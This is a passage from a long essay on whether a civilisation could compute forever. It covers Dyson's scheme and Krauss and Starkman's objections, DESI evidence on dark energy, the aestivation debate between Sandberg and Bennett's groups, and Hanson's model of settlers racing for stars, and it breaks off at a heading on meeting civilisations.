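Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that no civilisation can think forever in any expanding universe. Their simplest objection applies if dark energy is constant. A radiator could then never get colder than the de Sitter temperature, because radiation from the horizon would warm it. At that temperature, one second of experience for all of humanity would take at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the Sun's rest energy would last for about 2 × 10⁵⁹ years of experience. The horizon's radiation can't serve as fuel, because cooling a machine enough to use it takes more energy than the machine would gain.

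They intend their other objections to hold however dark energy behaves. One is that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. Suppose the density of whatever dominates the universe falls as 1/aⁿ as space grows by the factor a. For ordinary matter n is 3, and for constant dark energy it is 0. If n is less than 2, the expansion accelerates and only a finite region can ever be reached. If n is 2 or more, unlimited energy may come into view, but the civilisation still has to gather it. A machine that stays in one place can attract matter only by gravity, which is too weak to overcome the expansion at large distances. Machines that sweep up radiation also collect only a finite amount, because the radiation thins out too fast.

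Dyson's scheme needs only finite energy, so this objection doesn't refute it directly, but it matters because a civilisation with finite matter has a limited memory and a limited radiator. The argument also seems to overlook that settlers could fly straight from one galaxy to the next, where matter is concentrated, instead of sweeping up whatever was nearby. By Ord's reasoning, they would never run out of galaxies if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating.

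A hibernating creature also needs an alarm clock to wake it. An ordinary clock uses power and produces heat, so it has a minimum operating temperature of its own. If it has any fixed chance of failing per billion years, however small, it is certain to fail at some point over unlimited time, and nobody will be awake to repair it. Dyson also calculated that even at absolute zero, atoms in a solid occasionally slip past one another, so over about 10⁶⁵ years every rock flows like a liquid. A clock with solid parts would therefore lose its shape.

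Quantum mechanics creates another difficulty, because an object of fixed size has gaps in its energy levels and so can't lose energy in arbitrarily small amounts. The slowest vibration of a one-metre block of metal has a frequency of about 2,500 cycles a second. Below about 10⁻⁷ kelvin, there is rarely enough heat to excite even that vibration, and Dyson's formula for radiating heat no longer applies. Krauss and Starkman add that a machine that gives off heat with every computation must end each one in a lower energy state. An infinite number of computations would therefore need an infinite series of ever lower states, which no finite system has.

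Reversible computing could avoid some of the heat, but they give two reasons why it wouldn't be enough. First, it works best when the machine stays in balance with its surroundings. A machine of fixed size would eventually lose contact with them, because it would receive only a finite number of photons from the background radiation over all future time. Second, a machine with finite memory would eventually have to either erase data or shuffle the same data forever, and they don't count such shuffling as life.

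### Analogue life

In his 2001 essay *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson accepted Krauss and Starkman's argument about digital life, which stores information in separate states such as 0 and 1, but thought they were wrong about analogue life, which would store it in continuously varying quantities. His model was the intelligent cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Such a cloud would consist of charged dust grains that organise themselves through electric and magnetic forces, and it could store memories in the grains' positions and movements.

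A cloud can grow as the universe cools. The gaps between its energy levels shrink as it expands, so they can stay below the falling temperature. Krauss and Starkman had mentioned this possibility but said only that it "presents its own challenges". A solid object whose slowest vibration could still be excited at 10⁻²¹ kelvin would have to be about 800 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

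Growing also helps with memory. In 1979 Dyson suggested storing information in the angle between two stars, which a society could measure more and more precisely as the stars moved apart. The number of digits would grow with the logarithm of time, so each angle would gain roughly one bit whenever the age of the universe doubled. This is compatible with Bekenstein's limit on storage, which rises with an object's radius as well as its energy. But noise is a bigger threat to analogue records than to digital ones, because a digital machine can push a slightly disturbed bit back to 0 or 1, while an angle has no fixed set of values to which it can be restored.

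If dark energy is constant, switching to analogue life doesn't make the scheme work. The temperature still has a minimum, and the cloud can't usefully grow beyond the horizon, so its energy gaps can't shrink forever. If the temperature can fall towards zero, the objection about energy levels has a possible answer, but the one about alarm clocks is harder to answer. Two rocks in orbit could keep time for a while without power, but gravitational waves would slowly shrink their orbit. To have a real chance of surviving forever, a civilisation would have to make each sleep safer than the last, perhaps by adding more and more spare clocks. Adding clocks forever would take an unlimited supply of matter, and how much a civilisation can collect is disputed.

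Thinking forever also requires matter that lasts forever. Dyson assumed that protons never decay. Experiments show only that their average lifetime is more than about 10³⁴ years, and many theories predict that they decay.

### How DESI measures dark energy

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is making the largest three-dimensional map of the universe so far. It uses a pattern left by sound waves that travelled through the hot gas filling the universe for the first 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The waves stopped when the gas cooled and became transparent, leaving galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million comoving light years apart than a little closer or farther.

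Astronomers use this distance as a ruler. DESI measures how much the expansion of space has stretched each galaxy's light, which shows how large the universe was when the light left the galaxy. The apparent size of the ruler in the sky then gives the distance to galaxies from that time. Comparing many periods shows how fast space was expanding in each.

Researchers combine this map with two other kinds of data. The cosmic background radiation, light left over from when the gas became transparent, fixes the length of the ruler and the amount of matter. Exploding stars called type Ia supernovae all have nearly the same true brightness, so researchers can tell how far away they are from how faint they look. They are most useful for the past five billion years, for which DESI has less volume to survey.

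To describe dark energy, cosmologists use the ratio of its pressure to its density, w. If w is exactly −1, the density is constant. If w is above −1, the density falls as space expands, and if it is below −1, the density rises. A common formula lets it change with the size of the universe,

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w₀ is its value today, when a is 1. Constant dark energy means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

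DESI's first results, in 2024, came from 6 million galaxies, and its second, in 2025, came from 14 million. The table shows how strongly each combination of data disagrees with constant dark energy. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) gives the 2025 figures. The last column shows the effect of revised versions of two supernova collections.

| Data combined with DESI's map | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 map with revised supernovae |
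|---|---|---|---|
| Background radiation only | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | |
| Also Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | |
| Also Union3 supernovae | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Also Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a disagreement of 3.2σ about once in 700 tries and one of 4.2σ about once in 37,000. Physicists usually claim a discovery only at 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million. These figures assume that dark energy is constant, so they don't give the probability that it is. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026), a review of the evidence on both sides, reports that 3.2σ corresponds to odds of only about five to one in favour of changing dark energy.

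The supernova collections differ because combining observations from many telescopes is difficult. Pantheon+ merges 20 surveys, some with observations dating back to 1980. The Dark Energy Survey collection replaces most of these with one large sample of distant supernovae and six samples of nearby ones. Recalibrating that collection lowered the strongest result in the table from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) argues that the most reliable figure is the 3.1σ from DESI and the background radiation, which doesn't rely on supernovae.

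### What 2026 added

The Dark Energy Survey, which mapped galaxies from Chile for six years, has now tested the idea with all its data. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the survey's supernovae, its own measurement of the sound-wave pattern, and the way galaxies cluster and bend light. They found a disagreement of 2.2σ without DESI or the background radiation, and 3.0σ with both. Leaving out the supernovae gave 2.6σ. The best fit had w₀ above −1 and wₐ below 0 whichever kind of data they removed.

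Other studies have found similar results. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) found a consistent result using a separate survey of how matter bends light, though it also relied on DESI and on Dark Energy Survey supernovae. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae favours changing dark energy. The strength of the evidence also depends on the formula used for w. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas with three supernova collections and got between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. Because these studies share much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

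Critics have found several possible flaws in the result. According to *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w0wa Tension* (2026), DESI's evidence that dark energy is changing comes entirely from one of its groups of galaxies, and supernovae on their own add very little. If the measurement from that group were a statistical fluke, most of the evidence would disappear.

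We might also be misreading the background radiation. The first stars stripped electrons from atoms in the surrounding gas, and these electrons scattered some of the radiation on its way to us. The Planck satellite's data suggest that they scattered about 5 or 6% of it. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) shows that a higher figure would bring the evidence for changing dark energy below 2σ. Lahav and Shah note that a value above about 7% would make constant dark energy the better explanation. Estimates that leave out Planck's large-scale measurements are near 8%, but their uncertainties are large.

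Neutrino masses, however, are evidence that dark energy is changing. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three types add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts. If dark energy is constant, data from DESI and the background radiation require a total below 0.048 electronvolts, which is less than the laboratory minimum. If dark energy changes, the limit rises to 0.129 electronvolts, which removes the conflict. But the conflict could also disappear if the background radiation was scattered more than assumed.

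When researchers assume that w never changes, the best fit is −0.971, with an uncertainty of 0.021, which is close to the −1 of constant dark energy. If w does change, this is an awkward coincidence, because w must have been below −1 for long enough to balance its higher value today. Dark energy would then have grown denser for billions of years before it began to thin out, which the simplest physical theories don't allow.

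The dispute is about small differences. Lahav and Shah explain that if dark energy is constant, DESI's distant galaxies are about 2% closer than they should be and nearby supernovae about 2% too far away. In *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, Turyshev (2026) works out how errors in supernova brightness would produce a false change in w. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans calls herself "very convinced" by DESI's result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted it. Lahav and Shah, who belong to DESI and the Dark Energy Survey, choose the Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". This seems fair, because the evidence is too consistent to ignore, but one recalibration has already reduced the strongest result's significance by a full σ.

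### What each cosmic future would allow

A few researchers went further and claimed that the expansion has already stopped accelerating. They argued that supernovae from older stars differ in brightness, which had misled earlier studies. Lahav and Shah report that more detailed analyses don't support this, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, describes astronomers' relief. How dark energy will behave in the future is still uncertain.

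| What dark energy does | Galaxies within reach | Lowest temperature | Dyson's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Finite, out to 16.5 billion light years | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K | Fails |
| Fades to 1% of today's density, then stays constant | Finite, but more | 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ K | Fails |
| Fades towards zero so slowly that expansion always accelerates | Finite | None | Possible only if finite matter is enough |
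| Fades towards zero quickly | No limit | None | Possible if the other objections have answers |
| Gives way to collapse | At most all of a finite universe | The sky cools, then heats up | Fails |

Lahav and Shah work through an example in which dark energy fades rapidly, with w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85. In this example, the density of dark energy peaked about four billion years ago and will fall to about a quarter of its present value over the next 14 billion years. Matter becomes dominant again in about six billion years, and the expansion then slows down forever.

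Light leaving now would cover about 34 billion light years of comoving distance in the next 100 billion years, and about 125 billion in a trillion years. By then, light sent in all directions would have swept through more than 400 times the volume of the affectable universe, and it would keep going. A coasting probe would cover only a finite distance, so settlers would have to stop repeatedly to launch new ones.

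Larger structures could also form again, because once matter dominates in a universe with flat space, gravity keeps pulling galaxies into ever larger groups. This might bring more resources within reach of home, but Krauss and Starkman warn that the largest groups could collapse into giant black holes, along with their inhabitants.

The sky would cool much more slowly if dark energy faded. In the fading example, it would still be at 0.17 kelvin after a trillion years and would take about 2 × 10⁵⁵ years, rather than 1.2 trillion, to reach the minimum temperature set by constant dark energy. If matter decays before then, a civilisation could erase more bits per joule with constant dark energy, even though the temperature would fall forever only if dark energy faded.

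Constant dark energy limits both how much matter a civilisation can reach and how cold it can get, but slowly fading dark energy would impose only the first limit. If w stayed at −0.9, the dark energy density would fall as 1/a^0.3 and the expansion would accelerate forever, leaving a finite number of galaxies within reach. The horizon would keep receding, though, and its temperature would fall as 1/t, faster than Dyson's schedule requires. A civilisation could keep cooling, but it would eventually run out of new matter and have to overcome Krauss and Starkman's objections with a fixed supply.

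Dyson's scheme would still fail if dark energy faded only partway. The de Sitter temperature is proportional to the square root of dark energy's density, so if the density levelled off at 1% of its present value, the minimum temperature would be ten times lower. A joule would then be enough to erase ten times as many bits, but the total number of bits erased would still be finite.

A collapse is the least likely of these futures on present evidence. Lahav and Shah explain that it would require either dark energy with a negative density or fading dark energy in a closed universe, whose space curves back on itself, and current data support neither. In the simplest closed universe, which has no dark energy, light emitted before the expansion stopped could reach every galaxy before the end. The contraction would then squeeze starlight to shorter wavelengths and heat the sky. According to Prospect's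 *The science of eternity*, the sky would eventually become hotter than the insides of the stars and destroy them.

Life in a collapsing universe could try to think faster as the universe got hotter, but Dyson shows that this wouldn't work. If τ is the time left, the temperature rises as τ^(−2/3). Subjective time is the integral of that temperature, which is finite. The energy needed is the integral of the temperature squared, or τ^(−4/3), and this integral is infinite. Dyson wondered whether a civilisation could move enough energy around to break the universe open, so that part of it would expand forever. He didn't know whether this was possible, and nobody has shown how to do it.

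### Measurements that could decide

DESI has collected light from 47 million galaxies and quasars, about three times as many as in its 2025 results. Lahav and Shah expect its final map to improve the combined precision on w₀ and wₐ by a factor of 1.5. That probably won't be enough to reach 5σ if the best-fit values don't change.

Supernovae should help more. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, together with another telescope that will measure the distances of the host galaxies, should observe about a hundred times as many supernovae as all previous surveys combined. Forecasts suggest that three years of Rubin data would make the combined measurement four times as precise, which would probably be enough to reach 5σ. This depends on astronomers keeping calibration errors small. New surveys of nearby supernovae and a satellite that will act as an artificial star of known brightness should make that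 easier.

Better measurements of the background radiation would do little on their own to show whether dark energy is changing. *Can next generation CMB experiments discriminate between ΛCDM and dynamical dark energy?* (2026) simulated two planned experiments and found that they gave almost identical results once combined with existing galaxy maps and supernovae, which provided most of the precision. But such measurements can test the critics' explanation. The Japanese-led satellite LiteBIRD, due for launch in 2032, should measure the scattering of the radiation by electrons three times as precisely as Planck did. If the true figure is 8%, much of the case for changing dark energy will disappear.

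Even a 5σ detection wouldn't settle whether thought can continue forever. All these measurements cover only the past, and the formula for w gives strange results when extended into the future. In Lahav and Shah's example, w rises above zero once the universe has roughly doubled in size and then keeps rising without limit, which few physicists would take literally. No survey could distinguish dark energy that will fade to nothing from dark energy that will level off at a billionth of its present density. Dyson's scheme could work only in the first case, and physicists would need a well-tested theory of what dark energy is to tell the two cases apart.

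## Whether to spend energy now or wait for a colder universe

If dark energy is constant, the sky will keep cooling for more than a trillion years and then stop. A civilisation with a fixed store of energy has to decide when to use it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that it should wait. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through the summer, and suggest that alien civilisations may already be doing it, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. Bennett and colleagues replied that until a civilisation has used up everything else, it has nothing to gain from waiting. They are right that nobody needs to wait yet, but most of the benefit of a colder sky remains.

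### The case for sleeping

Even a reversible computer has to erase bits to correct errors, and the minimum energy this takes, Landauer's limit, is lower in colder surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule saved until the sky reaches its minimum temperature, the de Sitter temperature, could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. They expect the sky to take 1.4 trillion years to cool that far, though it would take only 1.2 trillion if distances double every 12 billion years. At that ratio, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future would allow about a hundred times as many erasures as converting the whole observable universe today.

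The minimum temperature gives a civilisation a reason to stop waiting. If the universe cooled forever, a saved joule would always allow more computation later, so the best plan would be never to use any energy.

In practice the gain would be much smaller than 10³⁰, because a working civilisation warms itself. If it fills a sphere of radius r and gives off P watts, it settles at a temperature of

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4),

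where T_dS is the de Sitter temperature and σ is the constant in the Stefan–Boltzmann law. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of 163 million light years. If it gave off a single watt in total, it would stay at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, some 10¹⁹ times warmer than the final sky. Spending more slowly helps, but only a little. Cutting the power to a ten-thousandth gives ten times as many erasures from the same store.

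The table shows three rates at which this civilisation could use up the ordinary matter in its supercluster. The last column gives today's sky temperature divided by the working temperature.

| Working temperature | How long the energy lasts | Gain over spending at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 360,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 270 million times |
| Close to the final sky temperature | More than 10¹³⁰ years | About 10³⁰ times |

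In the last row, the civilisation would need around 10¹⁶ years or more to radiate away the heat from each erasure. The first row assumes it must finish before its protons decay. Sandberg and colleagues say this would allow 10⁸⁰ erasures, which is fewer than the same energy would allow today, but their figures for power, duration and temperature give about 10⁹⁰. If protons do decay on roughly that timescale, the realistic gain for a civilisation of this size is a factor of a few hundred thousand, and a deadline ten times as far away would less than double it.

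### Patience, coordination and security

Sandberg and colleagues think an advanced civilisation would have few of the usual reasons for impatience. It would have dealt with most threats to its survival and have little left to learn from exploring more galaxies. It could also pause its minds, so that a trillion years would seem to pass in an instant.

But pausing minds does not reduce outside risks. Each year of waiting increases the number of erasures a saved joule allows by only about one part in 17 billion, the rate at which the sky cools. If the yearly chance of losing the whole store is higher than that, waiting lowers the expected number of erasures. With a constant risk of one in a billion per year, the chance of still having the store after 1.2 trillion years would be about 10⁻⁵²¹, too small for a 10³⁰-fold gain to offset. For waiting to help, the risk would have to be extremely small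 or keep falling, which Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation could achieve by slowly adding backup copies.

The plan also requires everyone to agree to it. If one group woke early, it could take the others' resources, so the civilisation would need rules that still held after its parts had lost contact. It would have to protect its store from outsiders too. Sandberg and colleagues propose leaving machines on guard, and expect defenders to have an advantage because they can keep far more equipment at home than an attacker could bring. They admit both assumptions are hard to judge.

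To explain why the sky looks empty, the hypothesis must also assume that some civilisations matured long before ours and spread widely, and that their sleep is almost invisible. In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg gave the hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10%, and joked that this might be because he came up with it. In April 2019 the interviewers' website added a note that a new paper strongly disputed the physics.

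### One bit of negentropy for one bit of error

Hanson had raised the main objection several years earlier on a mailing list. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, asked whether making a bit of negentropy doesn't take kT ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. Hanson (2014) replied in the same thread that negentropy runs out, rather than energy. A civilisation can swap a random bit for a blank one from its store, which uses up one blank bit whatever the temperature outside.

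Bennett and colleagues turned the argument for sleeping into a model to find out where it goes wrong. They checked their summary of it with Sandberg, who agreed that it was fair. The model has four parts:

- a memory tape, which starts blank and fills with random bits as the computer makes errors
- a reservoir, which supplies energy to do work but can't absorb entropy
- a bath, which stands for the background radiation, absorbs any amount of heat and gets colder on a fixed schedule
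- an eraser, which uses work from the reservoir to move entropy from the tape into the bath.

By Landauer's limit, erasing N random bits releases at least NkT ln 2 of heat into a bath at temperature T, and that energy has to come from the civilisation's reservoir. As T falls, the same reservoir is enough to erase more bits. In this model, Sandberg and colleagues are right that a civilisation should wait.

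The result depends on the reservoir being unable to absorb entropy, which forces all of it into the bath. Most real stores of energy are different. Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of metal, one at 900 kelvin and the other at 100, each with heat capacity C (the energy needed to warm it by one degree). An engine that runs on heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one can power the eraser, and the eraser can put its waste heat into the cold block. A random bit holds no more energy than a blank one, so the total energy of the blocks doesn't change. They end up at 500 kelvin, and their entropy has risen by

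C ln[500²/(900 × 100)] = 1.02C.

That is enough to erase 1.02 × C/(k ln 2) bits. The calculation doesn't include the sky's temperature because none of the heat went into the sky.

Stars today are far hotter than planets, and planets are warmer than empty space, so a civilisation has plenty of places to put entropy other than the sky. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that a civilisation can use the negentropy it already has "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

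### When waiting does pay

Eventually everything a civilisation controls would be at one temperature. It could then get work only from the temperature difference between its store and the sky, and it should wait for the sky to cool before using that difference.

Suppose the store has heat capacity C and temperature T₀, the sky is at temperature T, and x is T₀/T. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat it draws into work, where T_R is the store's temperature at that moment. As the store cools from T₀ to T, the work adds up to

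W = CT(x − 1 − ln x).

Each erasure takes kT ln 2, so the number of erasures is

N = C/(k ln 2) × (x − 1 − ln x).

A civilisation that spends its store when the sky is ten times colder gets 10 − 1 − 2.3, or 6.7, erasures in units of C/(k ln 2). If it waits until the sky is a thousand times colder, it gets 1,000 − 1 − 6.9, or about 992. The further hundredfold drop in temperature gives it 148 times as many erasures.

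A civilisation might try to benefit from both spending early and waiting, by spending at x = 10 and then running its engine again whenever the sky gets colder. The first round cools the store to the temperature of the sky, so each later round can use only the small temperature difference that has developed since the previous one. The table shows what the civilisation gains from these later rounds while the sky cools by another factor of 100, if the temperature drops by the same percentage in each round.

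| Later rounds | Units gained in those rounds | Total, including the first 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 101.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 6.7 |

With a smaller temperature difference, less heat flows and the engine turns a smaller share of it into work. Halving the temperature drop in each round therefore cuts the gain per round to about a quarter but only doubles the number of rounds, so the total gain roughly halves. A civilisation that uses energy continuously gains nothing after the first round.

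The same formula shows why using the two metal blocks early does no harm. Suppose the sky eventually cools to 1 kelvin. If the civilisation leaves the blocks alone until then, the hot one gives 892.2 units and the cold one 94.4, or 986.6 in total. If it uses the difference between the blocks now, it gets 1.0 unit immediately and 985.6 later, for the same total.

In this example, 99.9% of the erasures still have to wait until the sky is cold, and the share would be higher with a colder sky. Bennett and colleagues' argument therefore removes the reason to stay inactive today, but a civilisation that wants the most computation should still save nearly all its energy. It would also need very good insulation while it was active, because any heat that leaked into the sky would be lost permanently, and that heat could have made many more erasures possible later.

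A civilisation can use even a store at a single temperature without waiting. Bennett and colleagues suggest building a large insulated box around some of the background radiation, which becomes a second, colder store. An engine can then run on the temperature difference between the two. The heat stays in the box, so the civilisation can still use it when the sky is colder. It can keep building boxes until it runs out of matter. By this reasoning, it has to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it.

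Hanson advises running computers slowly but starting soon. Slow operations use less negentropy, and starting early gives a civilisation more time to save negentropy this way. He adds that the civilisation would have to stay fairly active anyway to watch for attacks.

### Cold places that already exist

Sandberg and colleagues considered cooling a computer below the temperature of the sky, but rejected the idea because they thought refrigeration always wastes energy. Bennett and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to. A battery can power a heat pump that makes one block colder and another warmer, and an ideal engine can then recharge the battery as the heat flows back. Cold hardware makes fewer errors, which is a reason to refrigerate a computer now but not necessarily to wait for a colder universe.

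Large black holes are already much colder than the background radiation. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will remain colder than the background for another 520 billion years. In principle, releasing a joule of heat into such a hole today would allow 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many erasures as releasing it into the background. This weakens the case for waiting even if energy is the scarce resource.

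The drawback is that this is slow, since a machine at a thousandth of a kelvin could radiate no more than about 40 megawatts into the hole, and a colder one far less. In 2014 Hanson thought that black holes, rather than the temperature of the sky, would most limit when a civilisation spends its negentropy. Matter usually reaches its greatest entropy in huge black holes, which take a long time to build and draw energy from.

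### Doubts about the model

The background radiation gets thinner as space expands, and a civilisation in a finite region can exchange heat with only a limited part of it. Bennett and colleagues treat it as an infinite bath, and they accept that this simplification might invalidate both their own argument and the one they criticise. Heat would also flow more and more slowly, no insulation is perfect, and their model leaves out the finite size of atoms. They don't know whether waiting would still be worthwhile in a more realistic model, even for a civilisation that had used up everything else.

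They also mention that photons might have mass. Physicists usually assume that photons have none, but experiments show only that any mass they have is below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. That limit is 10¹⁷ times the energy of a typical photon at 10⁻³¹ kelvin, which is about 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts. If photons had even a tiny mass, radiation might not behave as either side assumes at such temperatures.

Krauss and Starkman argued that a machine would eventually lose contact with the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues reply that if dark energy is constant, the faint radiation from the horizon never disappears, so the machine could always exchange heat with it, however slowly.

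### What to do before waiting

Whichever side is right, a civilisation should collect and protect matter early, because the expansion of space is carrying matter out of reach. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling sky as an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter already at a uniform temperature.

Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers who spread at light speed and used some of the matter they found to propel the rest home could multiply the mass of their home supercluster by about 2,700. They would use up or lose more than 90% of the matter within reach. If they could use only dense matter such as stars and planets, they would collect about a hundredth as much. That would still be a large gain, and it would multiply the gain from waiting.

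Efforts to move galaxies would be easy to see, and astronomers have seen none. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleeping civilisations nearby must care little about collecting more matter or keeping their settlements in contact. *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, admits that this is a problem for the hypothesis, because even a sleeping civilisation should have machines gathering gas and stopping stars from drifting out of their galaxies.

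The two accounts lead to different conclusions about stars whose light nobody collects. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could later convert the rest into energy would lose little by letting it burn. But if all of the Sun's light were saved until the sky was coldest, it could power about 5 × 10⁹⁶ erasures, nearly 10²⁷ times as many as the Sun's entire mass could power today. On Bennett and colleagues' account, unused starlight is negentropy lost to the sky, so any civilisation able to use it has good reason to do so now. Stars burning freely would then be evidence that no such civilisation is nearby. This seems the better reading even if waiting allows more computation, because, as a commenter on another forum post, also called *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, pointed out, a Dyson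 swarm that ran on light the stars were giving off anyway would not reduce the computing a civilisation could do later.

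## Whether rivals would waste what they settle

A civilisation can save its energy for a colder universe only if someone can make that decision and keep to it. If many groups compete for new stars, the fastest reaches each star first, and a group that stops to save anything may end up with nothing. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) concludes that in such a race, settlers at the frontier would turn whatever they could use quickly into more ships. The argument is convincing for the frontier, but much less so for the space behind it, which is nearly all of the settled volume.

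### The race at the frontier

In Hanson's model, a ship lands at a star and builds an economy, which then launches more ships. Nobody can enforce property rights in unreached stars, so each star belongs to whoever lands first. Settlers differ in their habits and pass them on to the colonies they start.

A colony that waits longer can launch more ships, which helps because most ships fail on the way. Let N be the number it can launch, and A the number needed for one, on average, to survive the trip. If N were greater than A, the colony's descendants would multiply at the frontier, and some could pull ahead by leaving slightly earlier or flying slightly farther. The frontier is therefore stable only when N = A, so that on average one ship from each colony survives to found another. Among the strategies that meet this condition, the one whose frontier moves fastest wins, after including the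 time spent at each star.

The table gives an invented example, in which ships travel at half light speed and about 10% fail in each light year.

| Years spent at each star | Ships launched | Length of each trip (light years) | Speed of the frontier (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 23 | 24 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 69 | 29 |
| 150 | 5,000 | 85 | 27 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 92 | 24 |

Leaving after 50 years is too early, because the colony is still growing fast and could soon send ships much farther. After 100 years its growth slows, and waiting loses more time than the longer trips save. Hanson therefore expects settlers to wait until local growth slows, and he suggests the same might apply to our own departure from the solar system.

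A group that uses resources for anything except ships falls behind its rivals. If a colony in the example used half its resources for other purposes, it could launch only 500 ships after 100 years, and its frontier would move at 27.7% of light speed instead of 29.0%. After 100,000 light years, it would be about 16,000 years behind. Even diverting 1% would put it about 200 years behind, and rivals would already have claimed the best stars.

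### What the racers leave behind

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up, so they use only resources that allow fast growth and then move on. If they collected all of a star's light for the 100 years they spent there, they would use less than a hundred-billionth of the energy in its mass. Unless they found a quick way to consume whole stars, nearly all of the long-term energy supply would survive the race.

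It matters more who controls the resources that the first wave of settlers leaves behind. In 1998 Hanson thought the region behind the frontier might be almost deserted, though he admitted that he had not properly modelled slower waves of settlers who could live on what the first wave ignored. A second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume. When a reader on a mailing list objected that squatters would follow the pioneers, Hanson called this plausible.

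Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson largely accepted the point. If a few settlers stayed at even a few stars, their descendants could soon fill the neighbouring ones. Competition discourages this only weakly, because leaving someone behind takes a tiny share of a colony's resources. It is hard to predict what these people would do with their stars, since the race does not select for any particular use. They might waste everything, but the model does not imply that they would.

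### How settlers could avoid waste

Settlers who want to use resources well could race as hard as everyone else and carry out their plans later. The instructions for those plans would add very little mass to a ship. If the extra mass slowed the settlers by one part in a billion, they would be only ten light years behind after travelling ten billion light years. With an endless supply of new galaxies, even that gap would eventually matter, but the expansion of space ends the race first.

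This strategy requires settlers to keep the same goals through many generations of colonies. Machines can compare copies of their instructions and correct accidental changes, but this doesn't prevent settlers from changing their goals deliberately. The number of generations depends on how far ships can travel. Hanson assumes that no ship can reliably cross a million light years in one trip, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes from the solar system directly to every reachable galaxy. If that works, one group could send the same instructions everywhere, and selection between galaxies would have little time to operate. Settlers might still race within each galaxy.

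Another option is to agree on rules before anyone leaves. Hanson thinks a central government could enforce them while the economy near Earth was still growing or innovating quickly, because later, richer expeditions could overrun anyone who broke the rules. Once growth slowed, rule breakers with a head start would be nearly impossible to stop. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg likewise recommends deciding early what should be true of all our descendants, while a light signal can still reach anyone within a seventh of a second.

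Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list reply to the programmer Wei Dai, estimated that the resources needed to enforce rules by chasing a group from behind grow roughly exponentially with the group's lead. In the example above, pursuers who flew without stopping would have to travel 119 light years to overtake a group that was 50 light years ahead, and they would need about 150,000 ships for one to arrive. For a lead of 100 light years, they would need 22 billion. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other settlers in the same area. That could work if nearly everyone at the frontier obeyed the rules, but if a rule reduced waste by slowing people down, the first group to break it would gain an advantage.

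Dai also suggested that if large regions each had a single government, they would need to race only at their borders, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

Property would be more secure in systems that people had already settled. Hanson expects even a moderately developed colony to be able to defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, so the first arrivals could keep their star indefinitely and would not need to use it up quickly. However, long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort even if they couldn't capture its resources, and owners who feared them would have reason to hide or to spend their energy early. Easy defence also would not stop the race for stars that are still empty.

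### When expanding civilisations meet

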